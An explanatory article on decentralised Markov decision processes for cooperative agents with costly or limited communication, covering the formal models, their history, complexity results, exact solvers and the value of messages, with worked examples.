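# Decentralised Markov decision processes for cooperative agents with limited communication

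## What problem do these models describe?

A decentralised Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a team acting under uncertainty when each member sees only part of the situation. The members, called agents, may be robots, programs or people. They share the same goal, so none has a reason to bluff or bargain. One agent may know something another needs, but passing it on takes bandwidth, time or battery power, or is impossible for long periods. Researchers have applied these models to planetary rovers, sensor networks, software that gathers answers from several servers and, more recently, teams of language models. Solving a model means finding a plan that specifies what each agent does in every situation it may encounter and, if the model includes messages, when it sends them.

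### Two robots that want to meet

The usual small example is Meeting under Uncertainty. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011; first published in 2004) gives a version in which two robots move on a two-dimensional grid. Each robot knows its own coordinates but cannot see the other. A robot that tries to enter a neighbouring cell gets there with some probability and otherwise stays where it was. The goal is to meet as soon as possible. The model expresses this by giving a small negative reward for every action, so the team's total reward is higher the sooner the robots meet.

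*Communication in Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes* (Xuan, Lesser and Zilberstein, 2000) presents an early form of the problem on a four-by-four grid. Two robots start in opposite corners, top left and bottom right, and each knows where the other starts. Suppose that each move succeeds with probability 0.8, and that the robots have agreed to meet in the top right corner, three moves from each. After two steps, the first robot knows its own position but can only work out probabilities for the second robot's position: 0.64 that it is one cell short of the corner, 0.32 that it is two cells short, and 0.04 that it has not left its start. An agent's belief is a probability distribution of this kind over what it does not know.

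Now suppose the first robot has had bad luck and is still in its own corner, while the second is one cell short of the meeting place. If both keep to the agreement, they need about 3.8 more steps on average, because the first robot has three cells to cross and some of its moves will fail. If they could compare positions, they would find that they are only four cells apart, pick a cell halfway, and meet after about 2.9 steps on average. Communicating would therefore save them about 0.9 steps. Whether they should do it depends on what they must give up to communicate, and neither robot knows beforehand that they are in this situation.

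### From one decision maker to several

If one operator could see and steer both robots, the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; the paper dates from 2000) defines an MDP as a finite set S of states, a set of actions, a table P(s′ | s, a) with the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The small grid has 16 × 16 = 256 states, one for each pair of positions, and 25 joint actions, since each robot can go in four directions or stay put. A policy picks an action for every state and time step. The best policy has the largest expected sum of rewards over the horizon T, the number of steps the operator plans for.

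If the camera fogs up, the operator faces a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Instead of the state, the operator gets an observation o, drawn from a second table of probabilities O(o | a, s′), where a is the action just taken and s′ is the resulting state. One blurred picture may fit several states, and earlier pictures can help tell them apart, so the policy has to map whole histories of observations to actions.

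The last change is to remove the operator, which gives the decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, in which each robot chooses its own action from its own observations. Goldman and Zilberstein write the two-agent case as a tuple, or ordered list, ⟨S, A₁, A₂, P, R, Ω₁, Ω₂, O, T⟩.

- S is the set of states, with a known starting state.
- A₁ and A₂ are the actions open to each agent.
- P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) is the probability of reaching s′ from s when the agents take those two actions together.
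- R(s, a₁, a₂, s′) is the reward for that step, a single number for the whole team.
- Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the observations each agent can receive; for the robots, grid coordinates.
- O(o₁, o₂ | s, a₁, a₂, s′) is the probability that the first agent observes o₁ and the second o₂.
- T is the horizon.

Adding more agents adds action and observation sets but changes nothing else in principle. With one agent, the model is a POMDP. The agents are a team because they share a single reward function, R. If each agent has its own reward function instead, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game, in which agents may have reason to mislead each other.

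A local policy maps an agent's sequence of observations so far to its next action. A joint policy consists of one local policy per agent, and solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. How well one agent's policy works depends on the other agents' policies. For example, if two robots are trying to meet, a policy that sends one to the top right corner works only if the other robot's policy leads there too.

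In most of this literature, "decentralised" describes how the agents act, not how their policies are planned. Goldman and Zilberstein assume that the agents can share everything before they set out, because the obstacles to sharing arise during the mission itself. One computer can therefore work out both local policies and load one into each robot, which then acts alone. The first robot could calculate the probabilities 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04 above because it knew its partner's plan, though not its partner's location. Machine learning separates training from acting in the same way. *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a central learner that has the true state and every agent's observations during training, and agents that afterwards act on their own histories and the messages they receive.

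### Who sees what

How much the agents can see, separately and together, matters more in these models than almost any other property. In a 2002 study, *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) classify problems by this property. Goldman and Zilberstein do the same, under slightly different names.

| Kind of observability | Condition | The two robots |
|---|---|---|
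| Full ("individual" in Pynadath and Tambe) | Each agent's own observation determines the whole state | Each robot sees both positions |
| Joint full ("collective") | All the observations put together determine the state | Each robot reads its own coordinates, and the state contains nothing else |
| Local full | Each agent's observation determines its own part of the state | Each robot is certain where it stands |
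| None | The observations carry no information | The robots move blind |

A decentralised MDP, or Dec-MDP, is a Dec-POMDP with joint full observability. Formally, a function J maps every pair of observations that can occur, (o₁, o₂), to the one state consistent with it. Despite the name, no single agent in a Dec-MDP needs to observe the full state. The meeting problem is a Dec-MDP, for example, and each of its robots observes only half of the state.

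Two variations on the robot example show that neither local nor joint full observability implies the other. If the state includes rough terrain that slows the robots down and that neither can sense, each robot still knows its own position, so the problem remains locally fully observable. But the two readings together don't determine the terrain, so the problem is no longer a Dec-MDP. If instead each robot has a sensor that reports its partner's position rather than its own, the two readings together still determine the state, but neither robot knows where it is. This second case requires an unusual sensor. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that joint full observability implies local full observability if each agent's part of the state changes only through its own actions and chance, and its observations depend only on that part.

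*Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) describes another standard example, the multi-agent tiger problem, in which two agents stand before two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. Either agent can listen, but listening reduces the team's reward and what the agent hears is sometimes wrong. Pooling what they hear improves the agents' guess about where the tiger is but doesn't make it certain, so this is a Dec-POMDP and not a Dec-MDP. The meeting robots, by contrast, can learn the full state by exchanging messages.

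### Adding messages

None of the models so far includes a communication channel. Goldman and Zilberstein add one by introducing an alphabet Σ of messages and a function C that gives the cost of sending each message. The alphabet includes a null message, which represents silence and has zero cost. The resulting model is the Dec-POMDP-Com, ⟨S, A₁, A₂, Σ, C, P, R, Ω₁, Ω₂, O, T⟩, or the Dec-MDP-Com when joint full observability holds.

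In each step, the agents act, then observe, then choose whether to send a message. Messages reach the other agent instantly and without error. Because acting and sending happen at different moments, each agent's local policy now has two parts. The action policy determines the agent's action from the last state both agents knew and the observations and messages the agent has received since then. The communication policy uses the same information plus the newest observation to determine whether the agent sends a message and which one. A robot whose move has just failed can therefore consider the failure when deciding whether to send a message, and consider any reply when choosing its next move.

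The agents look for the joint policy that maximises the expected value of

R(1) + … + R(T) − C(1) − … − C(T),

where R(t) is the team's reward for its actions in step t and C(t) is what its messages cost in that step. No message earns anything by being sent. Pynadath and Tambe make this explicit by splitting the reward into an action part and a message part and requiring the message part never to be positive. A message pays, if it pays at all, through the better actions that follow it.

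When communication is free, the message part of the reward is always zero, and the agents can provably do no better than tell each other every observation. The team is then in effect a single decision maker, and its Dec-POMDP reduces to a POMDP. When communication is impossible, or the penalty for a message is so high that no agent would send one, the problem is a plain Dec-POMDP. The interesting cases lie between these two extremes.

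Models differ in what one act of communication includes. Xuan and colleagues distinguish "tell", where an agent reveals its own state and learns nothing back, from "query", where it learns the other's state without revealing its own, and "sync", where both happen. After a sync, both agents know the whole state and each knows that the other knows it, so most of the earlier history no longer matters. Goldman and Zilberstein base their analysis on a similar joint exchange, in which all agents reveal their current observations as soon as one starts communicating, and the team incurs a single penalty. They also study which messages agents should send. If every message carries the same penalty and the observations together determine the state, no other set of messages does better than the observations themselves. This no longer holds when penalties differ, and a robot might do better to send one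 coordinate, or just its distance from a landmark, if that carries a smaller penalty.

*Decoupling Communication from Policy* (2026) notes that some methods include messages among the ordinary actions while others treat them as a separate mechanism. It uses two stages, first messages and then actions. For the theory, the choice is mostly a matter of convenience, because Seuken and Zilberstein show how to convert a Dec-POMDP-Com into an equivalent Dec-POMDP. The conversion makes two copies of every state, one in which only physical actions count and one in which only messages do, and the process alternates between them. A message becomes an action that leaves the world unchanged, receiving a message becomes an observation, and the penalty for sending it becomes a negative reward. Each original step becomes two, and each agent in a team of n must be able to observe every combination of n −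 1 messages. Keeping messages separate makes it possible to vary the penalty and study the effect.

### Prices and limits

The communication cost C is a number that can represent different things. Goldman and Zilberstein mention the bandwidth a transmission takes up, the risk of revealing something to a competitor, and the computation needed to work out what to send. C can also represent energy, since a rover that uses battery power for its radio has less left for driving.

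Time is a slightly different case because it needs no separate penalty. Bernstein and colleagues gave the example in 2000 of two robots that push a box together and have to stop pushing to talk. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. An agent that uses a step to send a message does not move in that step, and its teammates receive the message one step later. The agent gives up whatever the move would have gained, which is a lot when there is urgent work and almost nothing when it would have been idle.

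A model can also restrict communication with a hard limit, which rules out any plan that exceeds it, however good the plan is. With a penalty in the objective, by contrast, the team can always send one more message if the benefit outweighs the penalty. In *Receiver-Specific Interventional Valuation of Semantic Atoms for Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent Communication* (2026), each link between two agents has its own budget for a single round of messages before each action. The bandwidth study of 2025 instead fixes the ratio of message size to observation size, so at a ratio of one to ten an agent must compress a hundred numbers into ten.

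Real systems often have both. Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams*, study simulated search-and-rescue teams that minimise

expected mission time + η × (number of channel uses),

where a channel use is the smallest unit of radio capacity and η its price. On top of that, no agent may spend more than a fixed number of channel uses in one time slot, by default 100 per second. The limit turned out to matter little. In about 95 per cent of the scheduling decisions the price alone kept traffic below the cap, and the team proves that in those cases weighing each message against its price gives the exact solution of the scheduling step; where the cap does bind, the loss is at most the net value of one message. Their message formats are also a reminder that the price of speaking depends on how one speaks. An agent needs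 18 bits to announce which cell it is heading for, and roughly 1,480 for a status report in English.

A Dec-POMDP-Com limits communication by giving it a cost. The channel is always open, so agents are silent only by choice. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) lists it as the model of costly communication, alongside models in which messages arrive late, get lost or can pass only at certain times.

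### Signals without messages

Agents can communicate without sending messages when one agent's action changes what another observes. Goldman and Zilberstein call this indirect communication. For example, if one robot can see another, the two can agree beforehand to meet at one place if the first sees the second at location A, and at another place otherwise. The second robot then sends one bit by choosing whether to walk to A. A Dec-POMDP can already represent this, because its observation table O lets one agent's observation depend on the other's action. Searching for the best joint policy therefore includes searching for the best code of signals. Pynadath and Tambe still class such teams as having no communication, so in their work the phrase means only that there are no explicit messages.

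Observations can also carry information that no one chose to send. If some cells have room for only one robot, a robot in such a cell knows that its partner is elsewhere.

All the agents can see some features of the environment that none of them can influence. The robots might settle on one meeting place for sunshine and another for rain, then use the weather to coordinate without sending messages, but neither can infer the other's location from it. Goldman and Zilberstein define these common uncontrollable features but exclude them by assuming that every change in the system comes from the agents' own actions. They do so because the dependence such features create might call for a different analysis.

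### Where the models came from

Economists had the basic idea in the 1950s. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) suggested that a mathematical theory of organisation might begin with the team, a particularly simple form. Marschak and Roy Radner published the standard book, *Economic Theory of Teams*, in 1972, and Varaiya surveyed the results that year in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*. A team has a common utility function and an information structure, which specifies who observes what. The net value of an information structure is its worth to the team minus its cost, so working it out is recognisably the same problem as deciding whether a message is worth its cost. Varaiya thought the question was badly posed in so general a form and preferred to ask when one information structure is better than another for every possible payoff.

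Most of that theory covered static teams, in which everyone observes once and acts once. Control engineers cared about dynamic teams, in which one agent's action affects what a later agent observes. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen found that the best rule for a dynamic team may be nonlinear even with Gaussian uncertainty, linear observations and a quadratic payoff, conditions under which a static team has a linear optimal rule. Varaiya reports that this "perverse" result set off a search for information structures that restore linearity, and that nested structures do so. In a nested structure, each agent knows everything observed by the agents whose actions can affect what it sees. Later work on decentralised Markov processes usually took the information structure as fixed, often assuming that every agent learns the full state after a set delay. Xuan and colleagues pointed out that agents under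 such a rule never have to decide whether to communicate.

In the few years after 2000, artificial intelligence researchers made that decision part of the problem. Xuan and colleagues gave each agent a communication stage before every action. In the same year, Bernstein and colleagues defined the Dec-POMDP and the Dec-MDP and proved both far harder to solve than their single-agent counterparts. Pynadath and Tambe, who started explicitly from team theory, introduced the communicative multiagent team decision problem (COM-MTDP) in 2002 to test existing theories of teamwork. Some of those theories required agents to establish mutual belief at important moments but ignored the resources this would use. Goldman and Zilberstein presented the Dec-POMDP-Com in *Optimizing Information Exchange in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2003).

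The COM-MTDP and the Dec-POMDP-Com are nearly the same. In the COM-MTDP, Pynadath and Tambe start each step at a different point in the cycle, so that agents observe, send messages and then act. They also give each agent an explicit belief state and a procedure for updating it. This procedure could represent a noisy channel or a forgetful agent, but Pynadath and Tambe assumed perfect recall, meaning that agents remember every observation and message. Seuken and Zilberstein proved in 2005 that, under this assumption, each model can be translated into the other.

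## Why is planning so hard when agents cannot share what they see?

In a POMDP, a single agent with imperfect observations can summarise everything it has seen as a belief, which is a probability distribution over states. Two histories that produce the same belief call for the same plan from then on, so a planner can use dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step to find the best action for each belief. In a Dec-POMDP, a belief about the state is not enough, because each agent must also account for what the others have seen and will do.

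The tiger problem shows how this happens. In the version in *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A\* for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, Jansen and colleagues, 2023), the problem resets as soon as either agent opens a door, and both agents then hear something random. Suppose the first agent has just heard the tiger on the left three times in a row. If its partner has been listening too, the right-hand door looks safe. If its partner opened a door a moment ago, the tiger may have moved since the earlier sounds. The partner's choice depends on what the partner heard, which the first agent doesn't know. The team also earns more when both agents open the treasure's door together, so each agent has to predict the other's next move.

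The first agent needs a probability for every combination of a state and a history its partner might have had. Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin show in *Structural Results for Cooperative Decentralized Control Models* that this distribution is enough for the agent to choose its actions well. But the probabilities depend on the partner's policy, which the planner is still searching for.

A planner that chooses all the policies at once can use the occupancy state, a probability distribution over states and the histories of all the agents. The current occupancy state and a rule for what every agent does after every history together determine the next occupancy state, so the Dec-POMDP becomes an MDP whose states are these distributions. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, classes this as an exact reduction, which preserves the value of every policy and therefore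 the solutions. But the new MDP is very large. With two agents and two observations each, there are 4 joint observation histories after one step and more than a million after ten, and a single action must specify what each agent does after each of its possible histories.

This growth persists even when actions are predictable. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) considers teams whose actions always have the same effect in the same state. Uncertainty about the starting state is enough to produce many possible observation sequences for each agent.

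### Counting the policies

Each agent in the tiger problem has 3 actions (listen, open left, open right) and 2 possible observations. For a horizon of 4, a local policy must name one action for the start, 2 for the histories with one observation, 4 for those with two, and 8 for those with three. That makes 15 decision points, so each agent has 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 local policies, and two agents have about 2 × 10¹⁴ pairs. With one more step there are 31 decision points per agent and about 4 × 10²⁹ pairs. For n agents with |A| actions and |Ω| observations each, the number of joint policies is

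|A| ^ ( n × (|Ω|ᵀ − 1) / (|Ω| − 1) ).

The horizon T sits in an exponent of an exponent, so the count is doubly exponential in T.

Having many possible policies does not by itself make a problem hard. An operator who received both agents' observations and controlled both agents would have 9 joint actions, 4 joint observations and 85 decision points, which gives about 10⁸¹ policies, far more than the decentralised team has. But the operator can work backwards from the last step, choosing the best joint action for each joint history separately.

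The decentralised team cannot do this. Koops and colleagues write its problem as the operator's problem with the added constraint that an agent must take the same action after any two joint histories that look the same to it. After three observations in the tiger problem, each history of one agent is compatible with 8 histories of the other. The agent must choose one action for all 8 cases, and how well that action works depends on what the partner does in each. The partner is constrained in the same way, so changing one decision can change the best choice at many others. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) attributes the failure of standard dynamic programming to the same cause, the absence of a single decision maker with perfect recall.

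### The complexity classes

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. It deals with yes-or-no questions, so Bernstein and colleagues ask whether a given model has a joint policy with an expected total reward of at least K. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering this question. Five classes of problem are relevant here.

- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning a time bounded by a fixed power of the input size.
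- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the questions that a computer can answer in exponential time.
- NEXP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time.

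Each class includes the ones before it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Mathematicians have proved that P differs from EXP, and therefore from NEXP. Most expect EXP and NEXP to differ too, but no one has proved it.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that the planning problem is P-complete for MDPs and PSPACE-complete for POMDPs. They had also shown that decentralised control is NP-hard. Bernstein and colleagues raised that bound in 2000 by proving that Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents are NEXP-complete. So no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP, and if EXP and NEXP differ, no exponential-time algorithm can either. The results for all these models assume that the horizon is smaller than the number of states.

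A joint policy serves as the certificate. With the horizon limited in this way, writing down the policy and computing its expected reward each take at most exponential time, so the problem is in NEXP. To show that it is also NEXP-hard, Bernstein and colleagues translated tiling, a known NEXP-complete problem, into a Dec-POMDP.

### Two agents and a floor of tiles

A tiling problem consists of a square board with n × n cells, a list of tile types, and rules about which types may lie side by side and which may lie one above the other. The upper left cell must hold a particular type. The task is to decide whether any arrangement of tiles fills the board without breaking a rule. This is hard because the problem specifies n in binary. A board with 1,024 cells on each side takes only 11 binary digits to specify but has more than a million cells to fill.

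The Dec-POMDP that Bernstein and colleagues build from a tiling problem works like an interrogation of two witnesses in separate rooms. It draws two cells at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. On the board of 1,024 by 1,024 this takes 40 steps, and each agent ends up with the 20 bits of its own cell. Each agent then names a tile type for that cell. The team gets a reward of 0 if the two answers pass four checks, and −1 otherwise:

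- If the cells are the same, the tile types must be the same.
- If the first agent's cell is the upper left one, its tile must be of the required type.
- If the second agent's cell is immediately to the right of the first agent's, the two types must be allowed side by side.
- If the second agent's cell is immediately below the first agent's, the two types must be allowed one above the other.

If a valid tiling exists, the agents can agree on it beforehand and each look up its own cell. They then pass every check, so their expected reward is 0. Conversely, if their expected reward is 0, they must pass every check for every pair of cells that the process can draw. Passing the first check means that both agents use the same tiling, and passing the other three means that this tiling obeys the rules. So a joint policy with expected reward 0 exists exactly when a valid tiling does.

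Neither agent knows which cell the other was given, so each needs an answer for every one of the million cells, and those answers must be consistent with whatever the other agent says. If the agents could compare cells, they would need only two tiles that fit together for those two cells.

The translation works only if the Dec-POMDP stays small. Its state therefore records only the latest bit, the number of bits drawn so far, and whether the two cells could still be equal, adjacent or in the corner. Recording the cells themselves would require a state for each of the n⁴ possible pairs. The process draws each coordinate starting with its least significant bit, so checking whether one coordinate exceeds another by 1 takes no more memory than carrying a digit in addition.

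### When the team sees everything together

In this construction neither agent sees the record of how the two cells are related, so the model is not a Dec-MDP. For teams of three or more, Bernstein and colleagues got around this in 2000 by adding an agent that sees the whole state but has only one action, which affects nothing. The agents' combined observations then determine the state, while the original two agents face the same task as before. For Dec-MDPs with two agents, their paper could show only that the problem is PSPACE-hard and in NEXP.

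The 2002 journal version, which added Robert Givan as an author, closed this gap. If the two agents together must see the whole state, at least one of them has to see how the cells are related. An agent that learned this before answering could choose its tile to suit that relation. Bernstein and colleagues therefore have the agents name their tiles first and work out the relation afterwards. By then the state no longer contains the cells, so each agent has to repeat its own cell bit by bit.

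To stop the agents from lying at this stage, the process stores one randomly chosen bit of each cell and gives a reward of −1 if the agent repeats that bit incorrectly. Only the agent's partner can see which bit is stored, so any lie might be penalised. Because no reward in the model is positive, even one lie would bring the team's expected total below the required 0.

The arrangement lets each agent see one bit of its partner's cell. If that bit differs from the corresponding bit of its own cell, the agent knows that the cells differ and might depart from the common tiling. The proof therefore relies only on cases where the bits agree. In those cases, neither agent can rule out that its partner has the same cell, so both must answer from one tiling. Neighbouring cells always share at least one bit, so these cases test every rule.

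Two-agent Dec-MDPs are therefore also NEXP-complete, even though the agents' combined observations determine the full state. Planning is in P when a single agent sees the whole state, so the difficulty comes from dividing the observations between agents.

### Nearly optimal plans and endless missions

The tiling construction does not rule out that a nearly optimal policy is easier to find than an optimal one. On the board of 1,024 by 1,024, a team that fails for one pair of cells has an expected reward only about a trillionth below 0, so an algorithm that tolerated small errors would accept its policy.

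*The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein, 2003) shows that even finding a joint policy guaranteed to be within a fixed error of the best one is still NEXP-complete. It models a team as a multi-prover interactive protocol, a standard construction in complexity theory in which a verifier questions several provers that cannot talk to each other.

With no limit on the horizon, the question is undecidable: no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. This follows from a 1999 result by Madani, Hanks and Condon for POMDPs under several measures of long-run reward. A POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent, and Bernstein and colleagues turn it into a two-agent Dec-MDP by adding a second agent that observes but has no influence. The problem is already undecidable for a single agent, so decentralisation is not the cause.

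### What communication changes

Pynadath and Tambe proved that no communication policy beats full sharing when messages are free. This is because an agent with full information can work out what it would have known under any policy that shares less, and act as it would have then. Full sharing turns a Dec-POMDP into a POMDP, and a Dec-MDP into an ordinary MDP.

Pynadath and Tambe arrange the complexity results in a table by what the agents observe and what messages cost. The first three columns are full observability, the Dec-MDP and the general Dec-POMDP.

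| Messages | Each agent sees the state | All observations together determine it | They may not determine it | No agent observes anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Any cost | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Free | P-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |

Messages make no difference in the outer columns, where the agents have nothing to tell each other because either they all know the state or none has learned anything. In the middle columns, free messages greatly reduce the worst-case complexity, but the option of costly ones does not, because the "any cost" row includes every problem in the row above it. Pynadath and Tambe turn a Dec-POMDP into a problem with communication by giving it an empty set of messages. Goldman and Zilberstein also find that neither direct messages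 nor signalling through actions changes the worst-case complexity of any class of problems they study.

Even a tiny penalty for each message keeps the worst-case complexity at NEXP. In the tiling construction, the team needs an expected total reward of 0, and no step gives a reward above 0. Any chance of sending a penalised message would therefore bring the expected total below the threshold. A team that meets the threshold must stay silent, so its problem is as hard as it is without communication.

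The difficulty of finding the best plan may matter very little in practice when communication lowers the score only slightly, because a good plan may still be easy to find. Suppose that each bit sent lowers the team's score by a millionth of a point. The agents can then tell each other all 40 bits, losing 0.00004 points, and choose two tiles that fit, provided that such a pair exists for every check. Finding out whether they could have reached exactly 0 is still as hard as tiling the floor, but a plan within 0.00004 of the best is easy to find.

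Pynadath and Tambe note that even the easier problems in the table may be impractical to solve. A P-complete problem can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states, but that number grows quickly with the size of the team. Ten robots on a grid of 16 cells have 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, joint positions. Pynadath and Tambe also warn against reading the table as a ranking of designs. Switching off every sensor moves a Dec-POMDP from NEXP to NP, but the best plan for a team that sees nothing will usually achieve less reward.

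### How far exact solvers get

NEXP-hardness means that every algorithm will be slow on some problems as they grow, but a particular problem, or even most problems people care about, may not be hard. Goldman and Zilberstein identify classes whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to P, including an easier one in which each agent's part of the state and its observations are independent of the other's actions. Even without such restrictions, a real task may have structure that a solver can exploit.

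The best-known family of exact solvers for Dec-POMDPs without messages is multi-agent A\*. It builds a tree of partial joint policies, each of which specifies the agents' actions up to some point. For every partial policy, it computes an optimistic estimate of the reward the team could get by completing it, and it always extends the policy with the highest estimate. Since the estimates are never too low, the first complete policy it selects is the best one, and it never has to evaluate most of the others.

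In the original version, each extension fixed the actions of all agents after all their possible histories at a time step. At the fourth step of the tiger problem, each agent has 8 histories, so a single partial policy has 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, extensions. Koops and colleagues fix one action for one agent after one history at a time, so a partial policy has only 3 extensions. The tree becomes much deeper, but the solver can abandon a bad branch after a few choices instead of listing all the combinations.

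The solver estimates the best achievable reward by supposing that the agents reveal their observations up to some step without penalty, and then solving the shorter Dec-POMDP that remains. Extra information can't reduce the best achievable reward, so the estimate is never too low. Earlier solvers often supposed that the agents shared everything throughout, either immediately or with a delay of one step, which makes the estimates less accurate when knowledge of the state is valuable. In the tiger problem, sharing only the earliest observations works well because those observations become irrelevant later under the best policy. The solver also groups histories for which the same action is provably best, and stops computing an estimate when further work is unlikely to be worthwhile.

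Koops and colleagues compared their solver with GMAA\*-ICE, previously the best exact solver, and gave each an hour and 16 gigabytes of memory. The table lists the longest tested horizon that each solved and the time its fastest configuration took.

| Benchmark | Koops and colleagues | GMAA\*-ICE |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 12 (762 seconds) | 6 (16 seconds) |
| Mars rovers | 9 (160 seconds) | 4 (8 seconds) |
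| Box pushing | 4 (9 seconds) | 4 (131 seconds) |
| Firefighting, three houses | 6 (281 seconds) | 7 (33 seconds) |
| Broadcast channel | 500 (3,016 seconds) | 500 (385 seconds) |
| Recycling robots | 1,500 (113 seconds) | 80 (68 seconds) |

Neither the number of joint policies nor the horizon reliably predicts how long a search will take. For the tiger problem with a horizon of 12, the number of joint policies has more than 3,900 digits, yet the new solver found the best one in under 13 minutes. In the recycling and broadcast problems, the number of groups of histories stays constant over time, so a horizon in the hundreds can be easier than a horizon of 5 in other problems. On box pushing with a horizon of 5, the solver ran out of memory with its standard settings but finished in 6 seconds with a tighter estimate.

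Solvers that accept a small error can go further. Koops and colleagues cite earlier results for the FB-HSVI solver, which came within 0.01 of the best reward at a horizon of 10 on both the Mars and the box-pushing problems. Such guarantees on particular problems are compatible with the hardness of approximation, because that too is a worst-case result. On the broadcast problem with a horizon of 500, *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (2024) lists a policy worth 452.69 that took about a second to find. The exact solver needed about 50 minutes to find the optimum of 452.74.

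Other methods give up the guarantee of a globally best plan. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* targets problems with thousands of observations per agent and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own part. The team might still do better if two agents changed together, as when both robots are heading for a poor meeting place and neither gains by going elsewhere alone. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* restricts the search to policies that act on a summary of the history, and guarantees that the search converges.

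Breaking a joint decision into smaller ones also works outside multi-agent A\*. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) proves that a planner can treat agents who act at the same moment as if they moved one after another, without losing optimality. This changes only the planner's calculation, and the agents still act simultaneously, each on its own observations. Al-Husseini and colleagues have since extended the small-step search to teams that can communicate at some times and not at others, and the resulting plan is still guaranteed to be optimal.

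## What is a message worth?

The value of communication is the best expected team reward when agents can send messages, minus the best when they can't. It is never negative, because the agents can always choose to send no messages. Ronald Howard's 1966 theory of the value of information defines value in the same way for a single decision maker, as the amount a piece of information adds to the expected result of the best plan.

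Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, use the term more narrowly, for the value of communicating at one moment. It is the expected reward if the agents communicate now, minus the cost of communicating and the expected reward if they stay silent. This can differ a lot from the value of having the option to communicate. An agent with bad news may have a strong reason to send it, but the option of sending bad news adds little to the team's expected reward because bad news is rare.

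### Two sites and one informed agent

Suppose two agents must each go to site A or site B. Only one of the sites is good, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and only agent 1 sees which one it is. The team gets a reward of 10 if both agents go to the good site and 0 otherwise. Before they move, agent 1 can send agent 2 a message, which reduces the team's reward by c.

Without messages, agent 2 does best to go to A, and the team earns 7 on average. If agent 1 always reports what it sees, both agents always reach the good site, and the team earns 10 − c. But the agents can agree that agent 1 will speak only when the good site is B, and that agent 2 will go to A if it hears nothing. They still always reach the good site, but agent 1 sends a message only three times in ten, so the team earns 10 − 0.3c on average.

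| Plan | Expected reward | c = 2 | c = 5 | c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never speak | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Always speak | 10 − c | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Speak only when the site is B | 10 − 0.3c | 9.4 | 8.5 | 7.3 |

Speaking only about B beats never speaking whenever c is below 10. The value of communication is then 0.3 × (10 − c), because three times in ten agent 1 gives up c points to raise the reward from 0 to 10. Always speaking beats never speaking only when c is below 3. A designer who compared only always speaking and never speaking would therefore stop using the radio once c reached 3, and would miss out on 1.5 points on average when c is 5.

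The selective plan works because agent 2 can infer from silence that the good site is A, which raises its belief in A from 0.7 to 1. When the good site is B, a single beep from agent 1 is enough. The agents could also reverse the code and let silence stand for B, but they would have to send a message in seven cases out of ten and would earn 10 − 0.7c on average. Since silence is free, it should stand for the more common case.

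### Why speaking and acting need one plan

The code works only if both agents follow it. If agent 1 sends a message only when the good site is B, but agent 2 goes to B when it receives no message, the team earns nothing whenever the good site is A.

A small change to the example shows a less obvious difficulty. Suppose that agent 2 can inspect the sites before it moves, which costs the team 2 points and always reveals the good one. Without messages, inspecting is now the best plan and earns 8. Let a message cost 5, and consider what happens when the agents change their rules:

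- If agent 1 starts to report B, but agent 2 still inspects whenever it hears nothing, the team earns 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1.
- If agent 2 stops inspecting and goes straight to A, but agent 1 still never speaks, the team earns 7.
- If both change, the team earns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5.

Either change alone makes the team worse off, but making both makes it better off. A planner that improved one agent's rule at a time would stop at 8 and conclude that messages are not worth the penalty for sending them. The value of a message depends on what the receiver would do without it, and the receiver's best action without a message depends on when the sender would have sent one. The planner therefore has to choose both rules together, which takes much more computation when the mission has many steps.

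### Learning from silence

Becker and colleagues illustrate informative silence with a couple cooking dinner. Alice goes out to buy ingredients while Bob starts on the rest of the meal. If the shop has run out, they will have to cook something else. Bob doesn't need to keep phoning to check, because Alice would call if anything had gone wrong.

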